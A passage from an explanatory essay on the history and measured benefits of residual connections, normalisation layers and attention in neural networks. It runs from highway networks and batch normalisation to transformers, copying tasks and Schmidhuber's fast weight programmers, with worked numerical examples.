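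At 18 layers, the residual connections made no real difference to the final error, though training converged faster. At 34 layers, they cut the error by 3.5 percentage points. The deeper network does twice as much arithmetic per image, which increased the error with plain layers but reduced it with residual layers. The invented numbers in the first section illustrated this kind of interaction between architecture and compute.

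He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were unlikely to explain the plain networks' difficulty. Their networks all had normalisation layers, and they checked that the gradients were of a healthy size. Tripling the number of training steps did not help either. They guessed that deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly, but left the reason open. So residual connections do more than prevent vanishing gradients, and the derivation above explains only part of their benefit.

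Residual connections do not entirely remove the difficulty of training deeper networks. In *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019), a study of simplified networks, increasing the depth from 32 to 44 layers made the training loss 3.5 times worse without residual connections and 1.5 times worse with them.

### Who had the idea first

Connections that skip layers are much older than 2015. In the late 1980s, Plaut and Hinton's *Learning sets of filters* allowed them, and Lang and Witbrock (1988) trained a network in which every layer fed all the later ones. Fahlman and Lebiere built networks one hidden unit at a time, connecting each new unit to all the inputs and earlier hidden units. The optional table W in Bengio's language model was also a skip connection, running directly from the word vectors to the output. All of these connections had learned weights. They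 gave the signal a shorter route, but they did not add a layer's unchanged input to its output.

The first deep networks to carry the LSTM's idea over to layers were highway networks, which Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in May 2015, seven months before He and colleagues' paper. The fuller account by Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Training Very Deep Networks*, starts from this layer:

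y = H(x) · T(x) + x · C(x)

T and C are gates, learned like those of the LSTM. T sets how much of the transformed input goes through, and C sets how much of the original does. In the version they tested, C = 1 − T, so the layer blends the two. They started training with the T gates mostly closed, so that at first every layer did little more than copy its input.

The main test compared plain and highway networks of 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers, with about 5,000 weights per layer, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The researchers tried 100 random combinations of training settings for each design to make the comparison fair. Plain networks did very well at 10 and 20 layers but worse at greater depths. Highway networks did about as well at 50 and 100 layers as at 10 and 20, and at 100 layers they beat plain networks by a factor of more than 100. The earlier report, *Highway Networks*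 (2015), mentions networks of 900 layers.

Schmidhuber has argued for years that his group's earlier work deserves the credit for residual connections. In *Who invented deep residual learning?*, Schmidhuber (2025) traces them back to Hochreiter's thesis and describes the residual network of He and colleagues as a highway network with its gates left open. This holds for the general highway equation, where setting the transform gate T and the carry gate C to 1 gives y = x + H(x). It does not hold for the version his group tested, because opening one gate in that version closes the other.

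"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" does cite highway networks, as concurrent work. It objects that a closed gate stops a layer from passing on its input, and that highway networks had not shown better accuracy at more than 100 layers. Both sides have a point. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber clearly had the additive path with a derivative of 1 by 1997, and highway networks were the first to use it to train very deep feedforward networks. He and colleagues removed the gates and their parameters, compared otherwise matching networks with and without the additive path, and showed that greater depth improved accuracy on a large task.

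The essential idea behind residual connections was in print in 1997, but nobody used it to make very deep feedforward networks work until 2015. One likely reason is that few people had enough computing power to train a network deep enough to need it.

### Training deep networks without the shortcut

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) tested whether deep networks just needed more training, in which case residual connections would not be indispensable. They trained plain networks, without residual connections or normalisation layers, using ordinary backpropagation and a graphics card (GPU) that ran the training about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. They slightly distorted the MNIST digits before every pass, which gave them a practically endless supply of training images.

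Their best network had five hidden layers and 12 million weights, and it misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits. The previous best published result was 39 errors, from a more complicated method. A smaller network with nine hidden layers also trained without trouble but made 44 errors, so depth beyond five layers did not visibly improve accuracy.

The best network took 114.5 hours to train on the graphics card. The processor in the same computer was 40 times slower and would have needed about six months. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that processors of the 1990s were at least 20 times slower still, so training would have taken more than ten years. They concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms, and their result supports this for networks of this depth.

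Part of the explanation is how Cireşan and colleagues set the initial weights. A unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a random weight, so the typical size of the sum grows with n and with the spread of the weights. If the spread is right for n, signals keep roughly the same size from layer to layer, in both the forward and backward passes. Cireşan and colleagues drew their weights uniformly at random between −0.05 and 0.05 and used a stretched tanh curve from a 1998 paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues. For a layer of 1,000 units, these choices multiply the typical signal by about 1.04 at the start of training, if the units stay near the steep middle of the curve. With the logistic sigmoid and the same weights, the factor would be 0.23, and nine layers would shrink the signal to less than two millionths of its original size.

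Initialisation can therefore provide some of the benefit of a residual connection without extra computation. In Srivastava and colleagues' tests, carefully scaled starting weights were enough to train plain networks of 20 layers but not 50. Guided by later theory, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, trained plain image networks of 10,000 layers using only suitably chosen random starting weights. This result shows that networks this deep can be trained, but not that the extra layers are useful.

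Transformers have an additional problem with depth. In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved that in a stack of attention layers without residual connections or feed-forward layers, all positions converge on a single shared vector at a "doubly exponential" rate. This happens because each layer outputs only weighted averages of its inputs, and repeated averaging quickly makes the positions alike. Roughly, each layer cubes the remaining difference, so a difference of 0.1 becomes 0.001 after one layer and a billionth after two. A residual connection prevents the collapse because each position keeps its own contents and adds the average to them.

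Bobby He, Martens and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts*, where they trained deep transformers with neither residual connections nor normalisation layers. They chose the initial weights and modified the attention layers so that the representations of different positions stayed distinct. On two large text collections, these networks matched standard transformers, but only after about five times as many training steps. When the researchers removed only the normalisation layers, training was as fast as usual, so the slowdown appears to come from losing the residual connections.

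By the measure used in the first section, the residual connection therefore gives a compute-equivalent gain of about 5 in a deep transformer. Training compute differs by a factor of more than twenty billion between Bengio's network of 2003 and a current frontier model. The estimate of 5 comes from a comparison that favours the plain network, because its initialisation relies on theory that nobody had in the 1990s. Removing the residual connections from a transformer and changing nothing else would lose far more than a factor of five. The gain may also be larger in bigger networks, but nobody has much reason to train those without residual connections.

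### Recent changes to the residual path

Language models used the plain sum, x + F(x), for years with little change, but several groups have recently tried to improve on it. Hyper-connections replace the single path with several parallel ones and let the network learn how to mix them between layers. This improves performance, but DeepSeek reports in *mHC* (2025) that it also makes training severely unstable, because the network no longer carries an unchanged copy of the input from layer to layer. If the mixing enlarges the signal by 10 percent per layer, the signal grows more than a hundredfold over 50 layers, which is the exploding form of Hochreiter's problem.

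DeepSeek addressed this by constraining the mixing. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report of a language model that uses a modified form of this method with four parallel paths, states that the entries of the mixing table cannot be negative and that every row and column must add up to one. The table can then move the signal between paths but cannot change the total, however many layers there are. The Motif developers still had to adjust the scale of what each layer adds to stop extreme values from building up over many layers.

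Another line of work starts from a weakness of the sum itself. Every layer's output enters with the same weight, so the total grows with depth and each layer's share of it shrinks. As *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts, the team behind the Kimi models calls this dilution. Its replacement, Attention Residuals, gives each layer a weighted average of what earlier layers produced. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula:

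input to layer l = α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + αₗ₋₁vₗ₋₁

Here v₀ is the token's initial vector and the other v's are the outputs of the earlier layers. The weights α add up to one, and the network computes them separately for each token. This is attention over layers instead of over positions in the text. A variant saves memory by summing the layer outputs within each block and attending to those sums.

Luo and Cai (2026), in *Delta Attention Residuals*, found that the method's weights become more equal in deep layers, where the largest is only about 0.2, so the network hardly selects anything. They attribute this to the similarity of the running totals the method attends to, so they attend instead to the change each layer makes. In models of 220 million to 7.6 billion parameters, this lowered perplexity by 1.7 to 8.2 percent, or the loss by about 0.02 to 0.09.

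*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) tested the block version in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters and found that it reduced loss by about 0.017 and raised scores on school-level mathematics and other benchmarks by several points. Assuming a loss of around 2, Kaplan and colleagues' exponent implies that about 20 percent more training compute would give the same reduction in loss.

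## Normalisation layers, and networks trained without them

Every network in He and colleagues' comparison, plain or residual, had normalisation layers, so their experiment cannot show what those layers contribute. Good initial weights set the size of the signals only at the start of training, whereas a normalisation layer measures and corrects that size at every step.

### Three ways to normalise

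Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, give one formula that covers most normalisation layers:

y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here x is one number in the network, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the group it belongs to, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β, so it can restore whatever size and offset turn out to be useful. The methods differ in the choice of group:

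- **Batch normalisation (2015)** treats each unit separately and takes μ and σ² over all the examples in the current batch.
- **Layer normalisation (2016)** treats each token separately and takes μ and σ² over all the numbers in that token's vector.
- **RMSNorm (2019)** works like layer normalisation but sets μ to 0, so σ² is simply the mean of the squares.

Suppose a token's vector is (1, 7, 7, 1) and we ignore ε, γ and β. The mean is 4 and every number is 3 away from it, so σ is 3 and layer normalisation gives (−1, 1, 1, −1). The mean of the squares is 25, so RMSNorm divides by 5 and gives (0.2, 1.4, 1.4, 0.2). A vector ten times as large would give the same results.

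The output of batch normalisation for one example also depends on the other examples in the batch. If a unit has the value 1 for one example in a batch of five and 0 for the other four, the 1 becomes 2. If the other four values are 2, the same 1 becomes −2.

This dependence on other examples causes problems even for images. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) points out that the method does not work with a batch of one, and that batch averages represent the data poorly early in training. The problems are worse for text, where sequences differ in length, so few examples in a batch reach the later positions. The hidden state of a recurrent network may also have a different typical size at step 50 than at step 1, so each step would need its own averages. Averages taken over positions as well as examples would include later tokens, which a language model is supposed to predict.

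Layer normalisation and RMSNorm avoid these problems because they normalise each token using only that token's own numbers. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), most open-weight language models released after 2023 use RMSNorm, which omits layer normalisation's step of subtracting the mean. Its inventors, Zhang and Sennrich, had found that this step did little for quality and took noticeable computing time.

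### Fourteen times fewer steps

In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) tested their method on a version of Inception, a Google image classifier with 13.6 million parameters. Without batch normalisation, the network reached 72.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet after 31 million training steps. They then added batch normalisation and raised the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights.

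| Network | Steps to reach 72.2% | Best accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| Batch normalisation only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Also 5 times the learning rate and other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| Also 30 times the learning rate and other changes | 2.7 million | 74.8% |
| As in the third row, but with sigmoid units | never | 69.8% |

The paper's headline figure of 14 times fewer steps comes from the third row. Batch normalisation alone gave a factor of 2.3. The rest came from the higher learning rate and several other changes, such as a weaker penalty on large weights. But the original network could not use that learning rate, because its weights grew until they overflowed the computer's number format.

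The last row matters most for the 1990s, when S-shaped units were standard. Without batch normalisation, Inception with sigmoid units never did better than chance, which is one in a thousand. Here batch normalisation made the difference between learning and not learning. Rectified linear units had the same effect, though, since the original network used them and reached 72.2 percent without batch normalisation. (It did have an older technique, local response normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy found unnecessary once they had added their own.)

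### Why it works

Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation was "internal covariate shift", the change in a layer's inputs during training as the layers below it learn. Batch normalisation holds the mean and variance of those inputs steady. As a check, they trained a small network with three hidden layers of sigmoid units to recognise digits. With batch normalisation, the inputs to a typical unit in the last hidden layer shifted much less during training, and the network was more accurate. The experiment shows that steadier inputs accompanied better learning, but not that they caused it.

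Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued instead that normalisation helps because it smooths the loss surface, which is the loss as a function of all the weights. Backpropagation gives the slope of this surface at the current point. On a smoother surface the slope changes more gradually, so the program can take larger steps without overshooting.

Ioffe and Szegedy themselves derived a property that helps explain, without reference to shifting inputs, why normalised networks tolerate high learning rates. If all the weights feeding a normalised unit double, its output stays the same because the normalisation cancels the doubling, and the gradient for those weights halves. Each step is then half as large while the weights are twice as large, so the relative change is a quarter of what it was. Weights that have grown too large therefore change more slowly, which limits their further growth.

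Later networks that train well without fixing any means or variances also count against covariate shift as the main explanation.

### Before or after the layer

The transformer of 2017 applied layer normalisation after adding a layer's output to its input. Later models moved it to the start of the layer:

after: y = Norm(x + F(x))

before: y = x + F(Norm(x))

Suppose that x and F(x) both have size 1 and are unrelated. Their sum has size √2, so normalising the sum divides it by about 1.41. The training signal on the direct path shrinks by the same factor at every layer, leaving about a thousandth of it after 20 layers. Any other training signal that reaches the early layers has to pass through the F's. If normalisation comes before the layer instead, nothing divides the direct path, and its derivative stays at exactly 1.

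Transformers can apply normalisation before or after each layer. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) summarises the research on this choice. Normalising after the layer can make gradients vanish exponentially with depth, and it also produces larger gradients in the last layers. Xiong and colleagues found in 2020 that transformers that normalise before the layer train reliably under a wider range of settings, and this has become the usual design for large language models.

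When a network normalises only before each layer, nothing rescales the running sum as it grows, so each layer's output becomes a smaller share of the total. This dilution led the Kimi team to develop Attention Residuals. Byun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent*, tested another remedy called Peri-LN, which normalises both before and after each layer. With Peri-LN, a billion-parameter model had almost the same loss as with RMSNorm before each layer (2.884 against 2.877), but generated text about 17 percent more slowly.

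### Training without normalisation

If normalisation only keeps signals at a workable size, other methods should be able to replace it. Fixup, from 2019, tries to do this by choosing initial weights that prevent large activations and gradients at the start of training. Zhu and colleagues tested it on an image transformer, which reached 77.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.3 percent with layer normalisation. They had to use a much lower learning rate with Fixup to stop training from diverging. They were promoting a rival method, but they searched for a good learning rate for each one.

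Their own method, Dynamic Tanh, replaces each normalisation layer with

y = γ · tanh(αx) + β

where α is a single learned number per layer. They had noticed that layer normalisation in trained transformers acts much like a tanh curve. About 99 percent of the values pass through almost in proportion, and the extreme ones are squashed. The tanh does this without measuring anything about the current token.

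They trained Llama-style language models on 200 billion tokens each:

| Parameters | Training loss with RMSNorm | Training loss with tanh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| 13 billion | 1.53 | 1.54 |
| 34 billion | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 70 billion | 1.45 | 1.45 |

Each of the largest runs took about 8 × 10²² FLOP, so this is a serious test at scale. The starting value of α made a noticeable difference in language models, and Zhu and colleagues chose it by first training each model on 30 billion tokens. Wider models needed smaller values. In image transformers, training diverged when they kept α but removed the tanh, so the network still needs something to limit extreme values.

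Alekseev's theory explains why the tanh works and why it needs more care. In a simplified transformer at the start of training, the squared size of the gradient grows by some factor at each layer in the backward pass. The table shows the form of that factor when normalisation, a tanh or nothing precedes the layer. The last column assumes c = 0.5 for illustration.

| Before the layer | Factor at layer l | Growth over 100 layers |
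| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 + c | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Tanh | 1 + c/√l | about 6,000 |
| Layer normalisation | 1 + c/l | about 11 |

Layer normalisation divides by the size of the running sum, so deeper layers add less and less to the gradient. A tanh has a similar but weaker effect. In Alekseev's experiments with image transformers, networks with a tanh-like curve were indeed more sensitive to depth and initial weights.

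The tanh has done less well in smaller tests on language. Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, trained GPT-2-style models of 64 million to 3.8 billion parameters. On a million tokens, the tanh lowered the smallest model's loss from 9.38 to 6.82, because the normalised network had memorised its training text. On 118 million tokens, it raised the loss from 3.63 to 4.31, and it did worse at every size, by 10 to 28 percent. Two of six Llama-style runs with the tanh failed to learn. These were short runs of 5,000 steps, and a larger starting α narrowed the gap, so part of the problem was tuning.

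Byun and colleagues trained for longer, on about 20 tokens per parameter, and found a smaller gap. At 374 million parameters, the tanh model reached a loss of 3.30 and the RMSNorm model 3.22. At a billion parameters, the losses were 2.89 and 2.88. By Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, the tanh model would need roughly two thirds more compute to match RMSNorm at the smaller size and an eighth more at the larger.

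Two successors have closed the gap. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, searched for a better curve and chose the error function, which is also S-shaped. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, it matched layer normalisation at a validation loss of 2.94, while the tanh reached 2.97. But in all ten models whose fit to the training data they measured, including those for images, speech and DNA, the normalised version fitted best. Byun and colleagues' own method partly returns to normalisation, because it scales the input to the tanh by the input's measured spread, once per block. At a billion parameters it reached 2.80, better than RMSNorm's 2.88.

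Another approach controls the weights instead of the signals. In *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training*, An, Li and colleagues (2026) removed most of the normalisation from a model with 330 million parameters. Ordinary training with the Muon optimiser diverged at the highest learning rate they tried. Holding the weights to a fixed overall size kept training stable at every rate they tried and lowered the best loss from 2.81 to 2.74.

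Removing normalisation from a trained network gives the best evidence on whether the network still needs it. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a modified GPT-2-scale model in which fixed multiplications and additions gradually replaced all 25 normalisation layers during further training on 1.3 billion tokens. The model predicted almost as well afterwards, with its loss rising by only 0.009, to 3.21. The fixed operations can be merged into the weights of the next layer, so the finished network needed no normalisation, whatever those layers had contributed earlier.

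The last normalisation layer, just before the output, is the hardest to remove. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026), which phases out normalisation during training, attributes this to the loss. A network that is mostly right can lower its loss just by making all its scores larger, and the final normalisation layer limits this.

### What the 1990s already had

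Researchers in the 1990s knew that the size of a network's signals affects training. In "Efficient BackProp" (1998), Yann LeCun and colleagues recommended standardising a network's inputs to a mean of zero and equal variance, and scaling each unit's initial weights according to its number of inputs. Ioffe and Szegedy cite that paper for the finding that standardised inputs speed up training, and batch normalisation extends the idea to the inputs of every layer. The older advice set the right scale for the inputs and at the start of training, but did not maintain it in later layers as the weights changed.

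A researcher in 1995 could have added layer normalisation to any network with almost no extra computation. A layer of 1,000 units fed by 1,000 others takes a million multiplications per token, and normalising its output takes only a few thousand operations.

Normalisation would probably have done little for language models like Bengio's, with one hidden layer, because errors of scale had few layers to multiply through. Deep networks of sigmoid units would have gained much more, as the Inception experiment suggests. Even in small modern transformers, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured a compute-equivalent gain of less than 2 from better normalisation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), though they add that such changes make training materially more stable.

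Normalisation therefore mainly makes training reliable at high learning rates and in large, deep networks. It doesn't seem to give the trained network an ability it would otherwise lack. Reliability matters more than a factor of two to a laboratory that can afford only one attempt at its largest model, but it mattered much less for the small networks of the 1990s.

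## Attention and the limits of a fixed-size memory

A recurrent network stores what it has read in a hidden state of fixed size. Residual connections and normalisation make the network easier to train, but its state is still no larger after a thousand words than after ten. Attention removes this limit by giving the network access to what it stored for each earlier token. Attention first became important in machine translation, where the limit was easy to see.

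### A whole sentence in one vector

In 2014 several research groups translated text with pairs of recurrent networks. One network, the encoder, read the source sentence word by word and condensed it into a single vector. The other, the decoder, produced the translation from that vector, one word at a time.

Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, tested an encoder and decoder on translating English sentences into French. The encoder had 1,000 hidden units, so every sentence had to fit into 1,000 numbers. They scored the translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The network scored 20.99 on sentences of 10 to 20 words but only 13.92 on sentences of all lengths. Moses, a conventional system that translates phrase by phrase, scored 32.00 on the 10-to-20-word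 sentences and 33.30 on all lengths. The network translated one long sentence, about access to licensed marijuana and a ban on cannabis businesses near schools, into one about children's rights and a blood collection business.

Cho and colleagues suspected that the vector was too small to hold all of a long sentence, so the network kept some parts and lost others. But they had trained it only on sentences of up to 30 words, which could also explain the decline.

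### Attention in translation

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a vector for every source word instead of one for the whole sentence. Two recurrent networks read the sentence, one in each direction, and their joined hidden states at word j form the vector h(j). Before producing word i of the translation, the decoder computes

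e(i,j) = a(s(i−1), h(j))

α(i,j) = exp(e(i,j)) / Σₖ exp(e(i,k))

c(i) = Σⱼ α(i,j) h(j)

Here s(i−1) is the decoder's current state, and a is a small network that scores how relevant source word j is to the next output word. The second line, the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The decoder uses the weighted average c(i) to choose that word. Backpropagation trains the scoring network along with the rest of the model, so nobody has to mark which French word corresponds to which English one.

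They trained models with and without attention on the same 348 million words, for about five days each:

| Longest training sentence | BLEU with one vector | BLEU with attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 words | 13.93 | 21.50 |
| 50 words | 17.82 | 26.75 |

The attention model trained on the shorter sentences beat the one-vector model trained on the longer ones, so too little training on long sentences was not the main problem. The one-vector models' scores fell steeply as sentences got longer, while the attention model trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no decline even on sentences of 50 words or more. The attention model also had a second encoder network, so attention may not account for the entire gain.

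Another result from the same year shows that a single vector could do much better than this. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) used four-layer LSTMs without attention and were surprised to have no trouble with long sentences. Their sentence vector had 8,000 numbers. They also fed in the source sentence backwards, which puts its first words next to the first words of the translation and so gives the training signal a short path to start with. Reversing the input raised a single network's score from 25.9 to 30.6. Bahdanau and colleagues' best attention model reached 28.45, with a smaller network and vocabulary.

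On single sentences, scale could therefore make up for the lack of attention. Training took ten days on eight GPUs. By the rule from the first section, and leaving out word vectors that the network only looks up, it used about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or five hundred times as much as Bengio's 2003 language model. However, when *Deep Recurrent Models with Fast-Forward Connections for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) compared deep translation models with and without attention, only the model without it got worse on sentences of more than about 70 words.

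### Queries, keys and values

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, which uses attention within a single text as well as between two. Each token has a vector x, from which three learned tables of weights produce a query q, a key k and a value v. Loosely, the query stands for what the token needs, the key for what other tokens can find it by, and the value for what it passes on. The output for one token is

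output = Σⱼ αⱼ vⱼ, with αⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ/√d)

where d is the number of entries in a key and q·k is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. For all tokens together, this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, with the queries, keys and values stacked into the tables Q, K and V.

Suppose a language model has read "Ann says she" and is processing "she", whose query is (2, 2, 0, 0). The numbers are invented. Keys have four entries, so √d is 2.

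| Token | Key | q·k | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.844 | (10, 0) |
| says | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.114 | (0, 10) |
| she | (0, 0, 1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.042 | (5, 5) |

The exponentials add up to 23.80, and dividing each by this total gives the weights. The first entry of the output is 0.844 × 10 + 0.042 × 5 = 8.65, and the second is 0.114 × 10 + 0.042 × 5 = 1.35. Most of the output for "she" therefore comes from "Ann".

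Without the division by √d, "Ann" would get a weight of 0.98. Dot products tend to grow with the number of components in the vectors, d, and large ones push the softmax into a region where it is almost flat. This weakens the training signal, just as the flat parts of the old S-shaped curves did.

A weighted sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so swapping "Ann" and "says" would leave the output unchanged. The transformer therefore adds a pattern of sines and cosines to each token's vector to mark its position. It also runs eight attention operations, called heads, in parallel in each layer, because a single head would have to blend everything into one average, while several can draw on different tokens for different purposes.

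### The transformer block

A transformer block consists of an attention layer followed by a small feed-forward network, each with a residual connection and layer normalisation. In the 2017 version, the feed-forward network is

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The feed-forward network expands a vector of 512 numbers to 2,048 and shrinks it back to 512, separately at each position. Only attention moves information between positions. By Kaplan and colleagues' count, a standard transformer block of width d has about 12d² parameters, or 3.1 million at a width of 512. A third of them are in attention. The other two thirds are in the feed-forward network, a kind of network that researchers already had in the 1990s, though with a different nonlinearity.

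The translation model had six blocks in the encoder and six in the decoder. Language models such as GPT-2 keep only the decoder because they have no source sentence to encode. At each position, they set the attention scores of all later tokens to minus infinity. This gives those tokens a weight of zero, so the model cannot use the words it has to predict.

Vaswani and colleagues compared the transformer with the best translation models of the time:

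| Model | BLEU, English to German | BLEU, English to French | Training compute for French (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GNMT, Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S, a convolutional network | 25.16 | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The big transformer trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs. It beat Google's recurrent system at translating English into French with about a sixth of the compute. The smaller base model beat every earlier system at translating English into German, including combinations of several networks, but in French it did worse than the systems it was compared with.

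GNMT already used attention, so the comparison provides little evidence about what attention adds to a recurrent network. It measures the combined effect of removing the recurrence and changing several other parts of the design and training.

### Training every position at once

Attention has two advantages over recurrence, which would have mattered to different degrees in the 1990s. First, the model can reach every past token in a single step. Second, a transformer can process all the positions in a training text at the same time. The whole text is known in advance during training, so the model can compute position 1,000 without first finishing position 999. A recurrent network has to process the positions in order because each hidden state depends on the previous one.

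The table compares the two for a text of 1,000 tokens and vectors of 1,000 numbers. A step here is one pass through a layer, and the last row ignores constant factors.

| | Recurrent | Attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps in sequence, one layer | 1,000 | 1 |
| Steps in sequence, twelve layers | 1,011 | 12 |
| Steps between the first token and the last | 999 | 1 |
| Multiplications per layer | about 10⁹ | about 10⁹ |

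Twelve recurrent layers can process 1,000 tokens in 1,011 sequential steps rather than 12,000, because each layer can start on a token as soon as the layer below has finished with it. The backward pass doubles the number of sequential steps for both the recurrent network and the transformer. The transformer needs fewer sequential steps in training, but it loses this advantage when it generates text, because it must also produce each token before it can read it.

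The amount of arithmetic is about the same, but the recurrent network has to do it in a thousand instalments. That is a serious handicap on a GPU, which does thousands of multiplications at once. A recurrent network can keep a GPU busy by reading many texts side by side, but the GPU's memory limits how many. An ordinary workstation of the 1990s did its multiplications more or less one after another, so it would have gained almost nothing from the transformer's parallelism. This advantage of the architecture depended on hardware that came later. (Some newer recurrent cells avoid the handicap by leaving out the nonlinear function between steps.)

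### Early and late tokens

The other advantage, access to every past token, depends on the length of the context. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, with contexts of 1,024 tokens, and compared the loss at different positions. With the same number of parameters, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on later tokens. The transformers' loss kept falling as a power of the position, and fell faster in larger models.

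The study was mainly about transformers and included LSTMs only as a side comparison, so better-tuned LSTMs might have matched the transformers for longer. Still, a fixed-size memory would produce this pattern, because the two designs differ least when there is little to remember.

Two further findings suggest that long contexts help large, well-trained models most. Transformers learned short-range patterns first and longer ones later in training. Fairly small models trained on contexts of just eight tokens also predicted the very first tokens better than the largest models trained on 1,024-token contexts, because the small models could devote all their capacity to those tokens.

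The neural models of the 1990s processed so few words at a time that attention would have had very little to select from. To benefit from attention, a researcher would also have needed a network that processed hundreds of words at a time, and the text and computing power to train it.

### Copying

Copying tasks make it possible to calculate the limit of a fixed-size memory. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could read a random string and then repeat it. If there are D possible symbols and the string has length L, there are Dᴸ possible strings. A model whose memory has only S possible states can distinguish at most S of them, so it fails with a probability of at least 1 − S/Dᴸ. A string of 300 random letters contains about 1,410 bits, so a network whose memory holds fewer bits than that cannot copy such strings reliably, however many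 parameters it has.

A transformer doesn't need to hold the string in a single state. Jelassi and colleagues proved that two layers are enough to find the earlier place where the last few symbols occurred and output the symbol that came next. This method fails only if the same sequence occurs twice in the string. By their bound, the chance of a repeated five-letter sequence in 300 random letters is below 1 percent. Trained transformers seem to do something similar, since their accuracy began to drop when the researchers planted repeated sequences of five or more letters.

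The researchers then trained models on strings of up to 300 letters. Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-memory model, and LSTMs did not learn the task at all. A lack of capacity cannot explain this failure, because 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold such a string twenty times over. The LSTMs did not learn to use the space during training. The LSTM was also at some disadvantage because it had 40 million parameters and the transformers had 160 million, but it was the largest LSTM the researchers managed to train.

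In another test, all the models learned to copy strings of up to 50 letters. The accuracy of the LSTM and of Mamba, a recurrent design from 2023, fell to zero almost as soon as the strings got longer than that. The best transformer was nearly perfect up to 1,000 letters, but it used a special way of marking positions. Transformers using the common method did much worse.

The difference also appears in models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues gave an invented phone book to Mamba models and transformers trained on the same text, then asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Yet at equal size, the Mamba models had slightly lower perplexity. Perplexity averages over all tokens, few of which depend on exact recall, so two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in how well they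 answer questions about a given text.

If the name comes before the phone book, the model doesn't have to store the whole list. In a similar test with random letters, the recurrent models scored perfectly on strings longer than any they were trained on.

### Fast weight programmers

Something close to attention existed by 1991. Between then and 1993, Jürgen Schmidhuber described pairs of networks in which a "slow" network changes the weights of a "fast" one while both are reading. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, give the equations:

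a(t) = Wₐ x(t), b(t) = W_b x(t)

W(t) = σ(W(t−1) + a(t) ⊗ b(t))

y(t) = W(t) x(t)

The tables Wₐ and W_b stay fixed after training, while the fast table W changes at every token and acts as a short-term memory. The symbol ⊗ stands for the outer product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other and puts the results in a table.

Now take the attention formula and leave out the exponential and the division that makes the weights add up to one. Each value is then multiplied by its plain dot product, and the order of the calculation can change:

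Σⱼ vⱼ (kⱼ·q) = (Σⱼ vⱼ ⊗ kⱼ) q

On the left, the network keeps every key and value and compares the query with each key. On the right, it adds each key-value pair to a single table, then multiplies the table by the query at the end. In the example with Ann, the left side is 6 × (10, 0) + 2 × (0, 10) + 0 × (5, 5) = (60, 20). On the right, the table has the rows (20, 10, 5, 20) and (0, 10, 25, 10), and multiplying it by the query (2, 2, 0, 0) also gives (60, 20).

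The right side is Schmidhuber's 1991 rule if σ leaves its input unchanged and the fast network receives a separate query instead of the token's own vector. This simplified form is called linear attention. Schmidhuber benefits from the claim, but anyone can check the algebra, and *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits Jimmy Ba and colleagues with an earlier version from 2016.

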